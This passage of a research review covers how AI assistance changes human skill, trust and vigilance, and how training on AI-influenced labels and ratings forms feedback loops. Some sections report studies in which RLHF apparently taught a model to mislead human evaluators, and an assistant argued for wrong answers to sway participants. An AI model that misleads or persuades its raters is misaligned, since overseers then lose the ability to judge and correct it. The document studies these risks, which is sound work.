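But AI help can improve unaided performance. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, described in the same review, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In a third trial, by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

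The way people use AI may explain why these results differ, but none of these trials randomly assigned how participants used it. People who asked for complete solutions may have learned less because they were less motivated or found the material harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came closer to testing this by varying how much participants had to give up to request help with logic puzzles. They used help more when they had to give up less for it. Those who requested help did worse once it was no longer available, but they had still partly chosen whether to request it.

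Wu and colleagues also found that predictions based on these participants' aided performance overestimated their unaided performance. A hospital that estimated a trainee's unaided accuracy from aided work could make the same mistake and assign the trainee cases they cannot yet manage alone.

These experiments provide little evidence of how long the effects last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that the experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites a study by Karny and colleagues that found an immediate benefit from assistance and no later decline. A poor score soon after the AI is removed could partly reflect the difficulty of switching back to working alone.

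### How people learn what to expect from a machine

Trust can change much faster than skill. In three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, an automated system advised students as they identified ships on a display. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the probability that the next advice would be right. The system's accuracy sometimes changed without warning. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares several models of how people learn, using the answers of 240 participants.

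The simplest successful model was the delta rule, in which people adjust their estimate in proportion to how wrong it was:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(A_t - r_{t-1})$$

Here *r* is the person's estimate of the machine's reliability, and *A* is 1 if its latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α determines how far one answer moves the estimate. If a person thinks the machine is 88% reliable, a right answer differs from that estimate by 0.12 and a wrong one by 0.88. An error therefore moves the estimate about seven times as far as a right answer does, even if the person has no special dislike of machine errors.

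A version with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In this version, people keep one estimate that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They use the slow estimate unless the two are far apart, because a large gap suggests that the machine has changed. The table uses the average values fitted in one condition: a starting estimate of 78%, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a switch to the fast estimate when the gap exceeds 31 percentage points.

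| Latest experience | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Judged reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 20 right answers in a row | 88.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Then one error | 85.4% | 65.0% | 85.4% |
| Then a second error | 82.8% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Then one right answer | 83.3% | 62.5% | 83.3% |

Suppose a radiologist learns in this way and checks the AI's answers carefully only while they judge it to be less than 86% reliable. They would stop checking carefully after 15 right answers in a row. If the AI made an error after its twentieth right answer, they would start again, but would stop after two more right answers. Two errors in a row would lower their trust much more, but one right answer would almost undo that drop.

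Real people vary much more than this example suggests. Depending on the condition, one of the two delta-rule models fit best for only 26% to 61% of the participants whose data clearly favoured a single model. In a condition where the system's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70% and later recovered, 47% of these participants were best described as not learning at all. The analysis covered what people believed about the machine, not how often they followed it. People tend to accept advice more often when they think it is reliable, but what they believe does not always match what they do.

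The experiment also told participants about every error. Radiologists may not find out for months or years that an AI missed a cancer, and may never find out if nobody traces the case. If they count every error they fail to catch as a right answer, and rarely reject right answers, their estimate will settle near

$$1 - c\,(1-q)$$

where *q* is the AI's true accuracy and *c* is the radiologist's catch rate. The radiologist in the first section's table caught 30% of the errors of an AI that was right 85% of the time. They would come to believe that it was right 95.5% of the time. If this led them to check less and their catch rate fell to 20%, the AI would seem to be right 97% of the time. Less checking makes the machine look better, which seems to justify checking even less.

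In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) runs a simulation with a similar assumption, that users learn an AI's true quality only when they verify its answers. When simulated users could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, they checked less themselves. Making verification visible reversed this effect. The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible, but not that it happens in real workplaces.

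The kind of error also affects how much trust people lose. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer particular maths questions correctly. Seeing it fail a question that people find easy lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one. That would be sensible when judging a person, but how hard people found a question had no relation to whether ChatGPT got it right. On average, participants predicted that it would get 80% right, close to the true 82%, but their predictions for individual questions were almost useless. People can therefore trust a machine the right amount overall without knowing which answers to check.

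### Rare targets and the threshold for raising an alarm

People miss more targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect may explain why the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in routine screening than in a later session where half the scans showed cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so these were clearly visible to a reader who expected to see them.

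Finding a target depends on how well a person can tell targets from harmless findings and on how suspicious something must look before they raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much stronger evidence when targets were rare. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. The true increase may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

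AI triage can move this threshold by changing which scans a radiologist sees. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and a radiologist finds 70% of the cancers and raises false alarms on 7% of the healthy scans. An AI then clears two thirds of the scans, all of them healthy, so cancer becomes about three times as common among the rest. In the standard model, the radiologist's suspicion follows one bell curve for healthy scans and another, with a higher average, for cancers. If they adjust their threshold ideally to the new mix, they will find 86% of the cancers and raise false alarms on 18% of the healthy scans they read, with no change in skill. Total false alarms will still fall from about 70 to 59 per 1,000 women screened, because the radiologist reads far fewer scans.

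These figures apply when the AI clears no cancers, the scans it leaves are no harder than average and the radiologist adjusts perfectly. A real radiologist might adjust too much or too little, and might take a while to notice that the mix of scans has changed. The opposite shift could also occur if a hospital gives radiologists a separate list of scans that the AI rates as low-risk, because they may expect to find nothing and miss more of the few cancers on it.

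*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested both a changed mix of cases and AI support. Three radiologists read 758 old screening exams from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each exam and discussed any that either had flagged, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

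| Reading | Cancers identified | Healthy women correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half the exams with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half the exams with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the study, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and lowered their threshold for suspecting it. This can explain only part of the difference from the original screening. Under the simplest version of the bell-curve model, readers who lowered their threshold enough to raise detection from 61% to 81% would still have correctly passed about 94% of healthy women, but the study readers passed only 67%. The original readers were different people and had information, such as biopsy history, that the study readers lacked. These differences may account for much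 of the rest.

The comparison with and without AI is better controlled, because the same radiologists read the same exams, though always with AI second. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its advice moved the radiologists' own thresholds towards that setting. With AI, they raised far fewer false alarms, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed without it. By the same model, they were better with AI at telling scans with cancer from healthy ones, and found fewer cancers because their threshold had risen.

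A hospital might use AI both to choose which scans radiologists read and to advise on them. The first use could lower their threshold while the second raises it, and the net effect is hard to predict. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recommend monitoring radiologists closely, individually and as a group, after a hospital adopts AI.

The prevalence effect may also make it harder to catch an AI's mistakes. A reviewer is searching for wrong outputs, which become rarer as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls from 15% to 2%, a reviewer who behaves like the people in search experiments will demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output, and so will catch a smaller share of the errors. This is an extrapolation, since those experiments asked people to find things such as letters, weapons and tumours, not errors in a machine's reasoning.

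### Which changes can be reversed or put to use

The shift in people's threshold for raising an alarm seems the easiest of these changes to reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to raise an alarm when targets became rare again. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers even made people too willing to raise one. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that many other attempts to reduce the effect have failed. The laboratory successes also do not show how long an adjustment would last in a clinic.

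Feedback could also make trust more accurate while reducing vigilance. Telling radiologists promptly when the AI was wrong would help them judge its reliability. But Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned the result of every trial, probably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. A hospital might avoid this by mixing in test cases with known answers and giving feedback mainly on those, but it would have to keep the test cases from distorting radiologists' expectations about ordinary work.

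Trust rose and fell within a single session in the ship experiments, so it can recover from a bad run and decline after a good one. Those sessions included at most 160 pieces of advice, and users may become slower to change their minds about the AI as they gain experience. In the clinic, radiologists can correct their trust only if they find out about the AI's errors.

The Norwegian trial suggests that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. But the trial never tested its endoscopists on AI-free days while they were still using AI, so it cannot show that they lost any skill. Continued use can also raise reliability, as it did for the students who asked an assistant to explain concepts. The evidence that experienced doctors lose unaided skill is much weaker. Sánchez's October 2026 review relies on the Polish study alone for this claim and classes it as a signal, meaning a finding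 that still needs a stronger test.

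## Training on human judgments that the AI has influenced

A hospital that uses AI to assist its radiologists may later want to train a better system. The easiest labels to get are the radiologists' past diagnoses, but the radiologists made these after seeing the old system's output. If that output swayed them, the new system can learn the old one's mistakes, and it will then advise the same radiologists. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of process an ML model feedback loop.

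In the earlier examples of retraining, the hospital eventually learned the true diagnosis for each scan. Hospitals often don't learn it, because a biopsy or a second specialist's opinion costs too much to order for every patient. The hospital may then treat the radiologists' answers as the truth and score a new system by how often it matches them, so a system that reproduced all their mistakes would get a perfect score.

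### A model of the loop

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyzes where this process can lead. In each round, a company deploys a model, people answer questions with its advice, and the company trains the next model to reproduce their answers. The correct answers stay the same, but the quality of the human answers used as labels can change from round to round.

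They measure quality by utility, a score that rises as an answer gets closer to the truth. The score has a minimum and a maximum, and differences too small for the company to care about do not change it. The company cannot calculate utility because it does not know the truth, but researchers can in an experiment where they know the right answers.

The collaborative characteristic function gives the average utility of people's assisted answers for each level of model utility. If the model's utility is *u*, then

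$$\Delta(u) = u + \delta(u)$$

where δ(*u*) is the amount that people add to the advice or take away from it. On a graph with the model's utility on the horizontal axis and the assisted utility on the vertical axis, people improve on the advice wherever the curve lies above the 45-degree line. Wherever it lies below, they make the advice worse.

In the simplest case, each new model exactly reproduces the answers in its training data, so its utility equals theirs:

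$$u_{t+1} = \Delta(u_t)$$

The resulting series of assisted scores is the collaborative learning path. The path reaches a stable point when further rounds no longer change the score, which can happen only on the 45-degree line.

Sühr and colleagues prove that the path eventually reaches a stable point if, whatever the model's quality, people never make the advice worse or never improve it. The path never falls in the first case and never rises in the second. Because utility is bounded and every change that counts has a minimum size, a path that moves in only one direction must eventually stop.

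A real curve may lie above the line in some places and below it in others. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the line at least once. If it meets the line several times, the quality of the first model can determine where the company ends up. The company cannot tell a good stable point from a bad one, because at both its newest model matches the answers of the people it advises.

### An experiment with known best answers

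Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem to estimate such a curve. Participants chose among 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The task is hard for people, but a computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the best possible value. They recruited 1,408 people and analysed the answers of 1,289. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

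Some participants worked without advice. Others saw solutions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from about 72% to 92%.

| Advice | Model's score | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

A model that was 20 points better raised people's scores by only about three points. People who saw the weakest model's advice scored much higher than the model but slightly lower than people who had no advice, though the latter difference may be due to chance. People who saw the strongest model's advice scored about half a point higher than the model. This difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers treat 92% as a stable point.

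Participants could have scored higher without any extra skill. The screen showed the values of both the model's solution and their own, yet they sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's. They followed better models more often, but when they departed from a better model's advice, they were also more likely to submit something worse. If everyone had submitted the more valuable of the two solutions, both the curve and the stable point would have been higher.

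Larger bonuses for good answers, up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%, had no detectable effect on participants without advice. The researchers did not vary the bonus for participants with advice, so they had to assume that its size would make no difference for that group either.

What the company counts as a good answer also affects where the path settles. Without advice, people found the best possible solution about 20% of the time. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions as successes, people improved significantly on all six models, and no stable point appeared in the tested range.

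The main limitation is that the researchers did not run the loop of collecting answers, training a model on them and recruiting new participants for each round, because it would have cost too much. Instead, they trained all six models on optimal solutions, and each participant saw advice from at most one model. The curve joins six separate measurements, and the researchers inferred the path along it.

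The researchers later trained models on the participants' answers and confirmed that these models' scores covered a wide range, including those of the six models they had used. But two models with the same score can make different mistakes, and people may respond to them differently. A model trained on people's answers would tend to repeat human mistakes, which may be the ones people are least likely to notice. The knapsack task also let people compare the values of two solutions directly, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with an AI has no such values to compare.

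Some experiments suggest that influence can build up between people and AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The paper attributes this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify bias and partly to how people perceive AI.

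### Following the loop for several rounds

A straight line through the knapsack results for the weakest and strongest models gives a rough version of the curve:

$$\text{assisted score} = 0.781 + 0.158 \times \text{model score}$$

For a contrasting example, suppose that reviewers accept 92% of a model's right outputs on yes-or-no questions and reject only 12% of its wrong ones. The first section's formula for aided accuracy then also gives a straight line:

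$$\text{assisted accuracy} = 0.12 + 0.80 \times \text{model accuracy}$$

This line is below the diagonal whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time. The table follows both lines, assuming that each model exactly matches the quality of the answers in its training data. Both paths are illustrations, since the first extrapolates from measurements of people who each saw only one model, and the second uses invented reviewers.

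| Round | Knapsack: model | Knapsack: assisted | Invented reviewers: model | Invented reviewers: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.840 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.792 | 0.754 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.754 | 0.723 |

The knapsack path settles quickly because the line is nearly flat. Each round removes about five sixths of the remaining distance to the stable point, so the quality of the first model hardly matters. A company that first trained a model on unaided answers, which scored 0.909, would reach an assisted score of 0.925 in the first round and end up at the same stable point.

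Real training loses some of the labels' quality. If each new knapsack model scored only 95% as high as the answers it learned from, assisted scores would settle at about 0.919 instead of 0.927. That is only one point above the unaided score. As Sühr and colleagues point out, performance along a path can decline even when people improve on every model, if training loses more than they add.

The hypothetical reviewers' accuracy keeps falling towards 0.60. It drops by almost 12 points between the first and fourth rounds, but their agreement with the model barely changes, going from 91.6% of cases to 91.0%. Each new model also matches its training labels perfectly. A company that tracked only reviewer agreement and the match with training labels would see almost no sign of the decline.

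If reviewers accept right outputs with probability *s* and have a catch rate of *c*, the path settles where the errors they catch balance the right answers they spoil, at an accuracy of

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-s)}$$

Reviewers who catch few of a model's errors can therefore still improve it, as long as they rarely overrule it when it is right. The radiologist in the first section's table catches 30% of the AI's errors and rejects only 10 of its 850 right answers. By this formula, training on that radiologist's answers would raise accuracy from 85% to about 96% over many rounds.

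That result is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the radiologist catches 30% of the remaining errors in each round. A model that had learned the radiologist's answers would no longer make the errors the radiologist caught, but would still make the ones they let through. If the radiologist let the same kinds of error through again and stood by their own mistaken corrections, improvement would stop after one round. The model and the radiologist would then agree on every scan, and both would be right 88.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the radiologist without any AI.

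### Raters who use AI

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. AI can influence these judgments if raters use AI tools in their work or if the answers persuade them.

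Some raters use AI against the rules. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors who worked on OpenAI's models were fired for doing this. Mercor, a company that hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Under internal instructions, the people who check contractors' work were barred from using AI or AI-detection tools and were told to look for overall patterns instead. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Cox gives no rate, and the dismissals include only people whose employers noticed.

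Researchers who collect written answers from online workers sometimes receive text generated by a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these 100, 38 had run studies to collect training data for machine learning, and 44 had noticed answers generated by a language model. Six of the 44 had kept the generated answers in their data without labelling them or treating them differently.

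The 44% is a share of researchers and doesn't show how many workers use AI. On workers' use, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Most of the clues researchers relied on were features of the writing, such as an AI-like style. A rater who only picks the better of two answers leaves no writing to inspect, so copying an AI's choice is probably harder to detect.

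Companies and researchers also deliberately give annotators AI suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The researchers combined five people's answers for each quote by majority vote and graded the model against the result. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the labels people chose and adds few others.

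GPT-4's labels, which were the same in both comparisons, scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. People applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels.

These labels depend on interpretation, so the unassisted answers are not necessarily correct. Some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. But the experiment shows that a model's measured performance can rise by 0.32 even when the model does not change. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how often they adopted them.

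When questions have factual answers, researchers can tell whether AI assistance helps or harms human judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters check sentences written by the chatbot Gemini, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking AI. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

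Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right, at about 85%, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. However, more of the raters' errors matched the AI's, and a model trained on their labels would learn those errors.

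The effect of the same help also changed over time. By a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters only the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than they were without help. A company that had tested its rating tool only in the earlier round would not have known that the tool was now making the labels worse.

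### Raters who are persuaded by wrong answers

An AI's answers can influence even raters who use no AI tools, because fluent writing can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good ones, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to resist a model that keeps misleading them. Participants answered difficult two-choice questions about topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant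 persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

The participants were not professional raters, and five conversations gave them less experience than raters get in months of work. But raters whose employers never check their judgments against the truth are in the same position as the group without feedback, so more experience with the model may not teach them when to distrust it.

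Training on their approval could then make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. An earlier study seemed to show this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers within three minutes, or its programs within ten, before and after RLHF. The training made people approve more outputs, although the model was barely more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, which is 100% minus their catch rate.

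| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long text, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a long text, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. That incentive follows from rewarding approval instead of correctness. However, the percentages in the table do not reliably show how much ordinary RLHF lowers a rater's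 catch rate.

### What agreement with the model can show

Companies often know how often a rater agrees with a model but not how often the rater is right. If the two judge independently, agreement is useful evidence. On a yes-or-no question, a rater with accuracy *p* and a model with accuracy *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the company knows that the model is right 90% of the time, it can solve this equation for *p* to estimate the rater's reliability without checking any of the rater's answers. The table applies this method to two invented raters. The first judges every case alone. The second would be right 70% of the time alone, but copies the model's answer on a random half of the cases.

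| Rater | Accuracy | Catch rate | Agreement with model | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case alone | 85% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| Copies half the answers | 80% | 35% | 83% | 91% |

The equation gives the right answer for the independent rater. It overrates the copying rater by 11 points and wrongly ranks the copying rater above the independent one, because every copied answer counts as agreement whether or not it is right. The ranking is most wrong about the skill that matters most for oversight, since the independent rater catches more than twice as many of the model's mistakes.

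Asking more raters does not remove the AI's influence if they all see the same suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, but 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen. Researchers usually treat agreement among annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable, but most of the extra agreement here came from seeing the same suggestions.

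Hiding the model's output from raters removes this influence but may not make their judgments independent of the model's. If the company trained the model on the same raters' earlier answers, the model may have learned their mistakes. A rater who always misreads one kind of case would then agree with the model about it without seeing the model's answer.

Ordinary checks on a reward model may not reveal bad labels either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) drew on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another. Annotators in its experiments did not notice that their preferences had been swapped, and reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard measures of quality.

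Estimates of rater reliability can also become self-fulfilling when they are based on agreement with the model. Suppose a company gives more weight to the copying rater's labels because that rater agrees with the model more often. The next model will learn more from labels that repeat the old model's errors, and will probably agree with the copying rater even more. The independent rater, who correctly overruled those errors, will then look less reliable. If the company had given the independent rater more weight, the next model would have learned more of the corrections.

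The company can break this pattern only with information from outside the loop between doctor and model. Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts verify diagnoses before a company trains on them, or that doctors follow up with patients to see whether the first diagnosis was right. At the least, they argue, companies should train only on decisions they have good reason to believe are correct. Agreement between the doctor and the current model is not enough, because keeping only the cases where they agree would discard every model error the doctor caught.

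## Deciding when to defer to a person whose reliability changes

A hospital that checks its radiologist's readings against true diagnoses still has to decide which scans to hand to the radiologist. The standard deferral rule assumes that the radiologist's accuracy on a given kind of scan never changes. Two methods from 2026 drop that assumption. One tracks a person's accuracy over time, and the other also accounts for how being handed a case can make the person less accurate on the next one.

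### The deferral rule with time added

Mou and colleagues add a time index *t* to the person's side of the rule, so that the system should defer when

$$P_t(m_t = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x)$$

Here *t* is the position of a case in the sequence, such as the fortieth scan of the day. Only the left side depends on time, because the method assumes that the link between scans and diagnoses stays the same. The system's best answer to a given scan therefore stays the same, and only the decision about who should answer can change.

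Tracking a person's accuracy helps only if it crosses the model's. If the model's answer is 85% likely to be correct, a radiologist whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% over the day should read the scan in the morning but not in the late afternoon.

### Learning from a person's recent answers

The system has to estimate the left side of the rule. Mou and colleagues do this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of the earlier items forward. Each case goes through the same steps:

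1. An image network turns the image into a list of features.
2. The recurrent part combines these features with its running summary and with whether the person was right on the last deferred case.
3. The network produces a score for each possible answer and a score for deferring.
4. The system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as the best answer's score.
5. If the system defers and someone later verifies the person's answer, the result becomes an input for the next case. Otherwise the network keeps using the last result it had.

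In training, only the cases the person got right push the deferral score up. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the comparison in step 4 matches the rule above. The researchers also built a simpler version that uses no feedback and has a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence.

They first tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They simulated the person, using the accuracy of a real annotator over time. Of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images, 18 were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. The researchers chose three of these 18. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, and annotator 54 declined more gradually. The table gives the accuracy of the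 person and the model together.

| Annotator | Standard deferral | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Removing the feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from learning when in a session each annotator tends to get worse, and the simpler version did about as well as the recurrent network. The simulated annotators followed the same reliability curve in training and testing, so the system could rely on the timing it had learned and had little need to monitor them.

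Feedback helped more when an annotator departed from the timetable. When the researchers lowered accuracy by 15 points for five consecutive images, feedback added between 0.20 and 0.58 points during the dip. But the method's total advantage over standard deferral shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454 and from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004. In another test, the session continued past the 50 steps used in training, and annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than at step 50. The recurrent system then did 1.6 points worse than standard deferral, so feedback did not make up for a timetable that no longer applied.

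Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' recorded answers in place of the simulation. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last was not statistically significant. In the simulation, accuracy depends only on the time step, whereas the recorded answers also reflect which images each annotator found hard. The similar gains suggest this simplification did little harm. But the researchers had estimated each annotator's accuracy curve from these same 200 answers, so the system already had information about when the annotator would get worse. A second session with the same person would be a stronger test, because annotator 454 might not lose concentration at the same point again.

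The chest X-ray experiment used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 images, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it. Averaged over 14 findings, AUROC was 0.792 with standard deferral and 0.836 with the recurrent network. When the radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern taken from emergency-department work, the averages were 0.774 and 0.806.

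These gains depend on how strongly the radiologist's accuracy varied. The pattern of variation came from a study of 117,402 reports, which found that radiology residents' preliminary versions matched the final ones less closely as the day went on. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the range of accuracies measured for three real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. That drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. This test shows that the method can follow large swings in accuracy, but a hospital whose radiologists vary by a normal amount might gain almost nothing.

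### When each deferral affects the next

In these simulations, people get worse at the same point in the session however many cases the system gives them. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy depend on the work itself. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases that the person has handled in the session, written ρ. The count goes up by one whenever the system defers and stays the same whenever the system answers. The person's accuracy *w*(ρ) rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

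$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - \rho_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here *w*<sub>peak</sub> and *w*<sub>base</sub> are the highest and lowest levels, ρ<sub>mid</sub> is the workload at which half the decline has happened, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first ten cases the person handles, then falls to about 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

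Deferring to a person can make them less accurate on later cases, which the standard rule ignores. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of scans when fresh and 80% after reading a batch of 100. A batch of easy scans arrives first, followed by a batch of hard ones. The system is right on 90% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones.

| Easy scans | Hard scans | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
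| Radiologist, fresh (95%) | Radiologist, tired (80%) | 175 |
| Radiologist, fresh (95%) | System (60%) | 155 |
| System (90%) | Radiologist, fresh (95%) | 185 |
| System (90%) | System (60%) | 150 |

The standard rule hands over both batches, even if it uses the radiologist's exact accuracy at each moment, because the radiologist is better than the system each time. Keeping the easy batch gives ten more correct answers. In general, the system should defer only if the immediate gain is at least as large as the later loss:

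$$w(\rho) - \max_k P(y = k \mid x) \;\ge\; V(\rho) - V(\rho + 1)$$

*V*(ρ) is the expected number of remaining cases that the person and the system will get right if the person starts them with workload ρ and the system makes the best possible choices. In the example, if each batch counts as one unit of work, handing over the easy batch gains 5 correct answers now and loses 15 later. During the warm-up, the right side can be negative. When it is, the system should hand over some cases that it could answer slightly better itself, because practice makes the person more accurate on later cases.

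A real system cannot calculate *V* exactly because the upcoming cases are unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead train FALCON by reinforcement learning, using trial and error over many simulated sessions with different fatigue curves. FALCON's inputs are the image and the workload count. The designer sets a minimum and maximum number of cases that go to the person, and training penalises policies that go outside this range.

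The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier deferral methods on image sets. Each score in the table summarises accuracy over the range from the person deciding everything to the AI deciding everything, with 100 as the maximum.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 100 categories | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Emotions evoked by photographs | 63.3 | 64.4 |
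| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |

When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead on the everyday objects was 0.8 points for people who hardly tired, 3.8 for people who tired normally and 5.0 for people who tired quickly. Adding a memory to an earlier method, without FALCON's training for long-term results, improved its performance when the AI handled most cases but worsened it when many went to the person. Much of FALCON's advantage therefore seems to come from that training.

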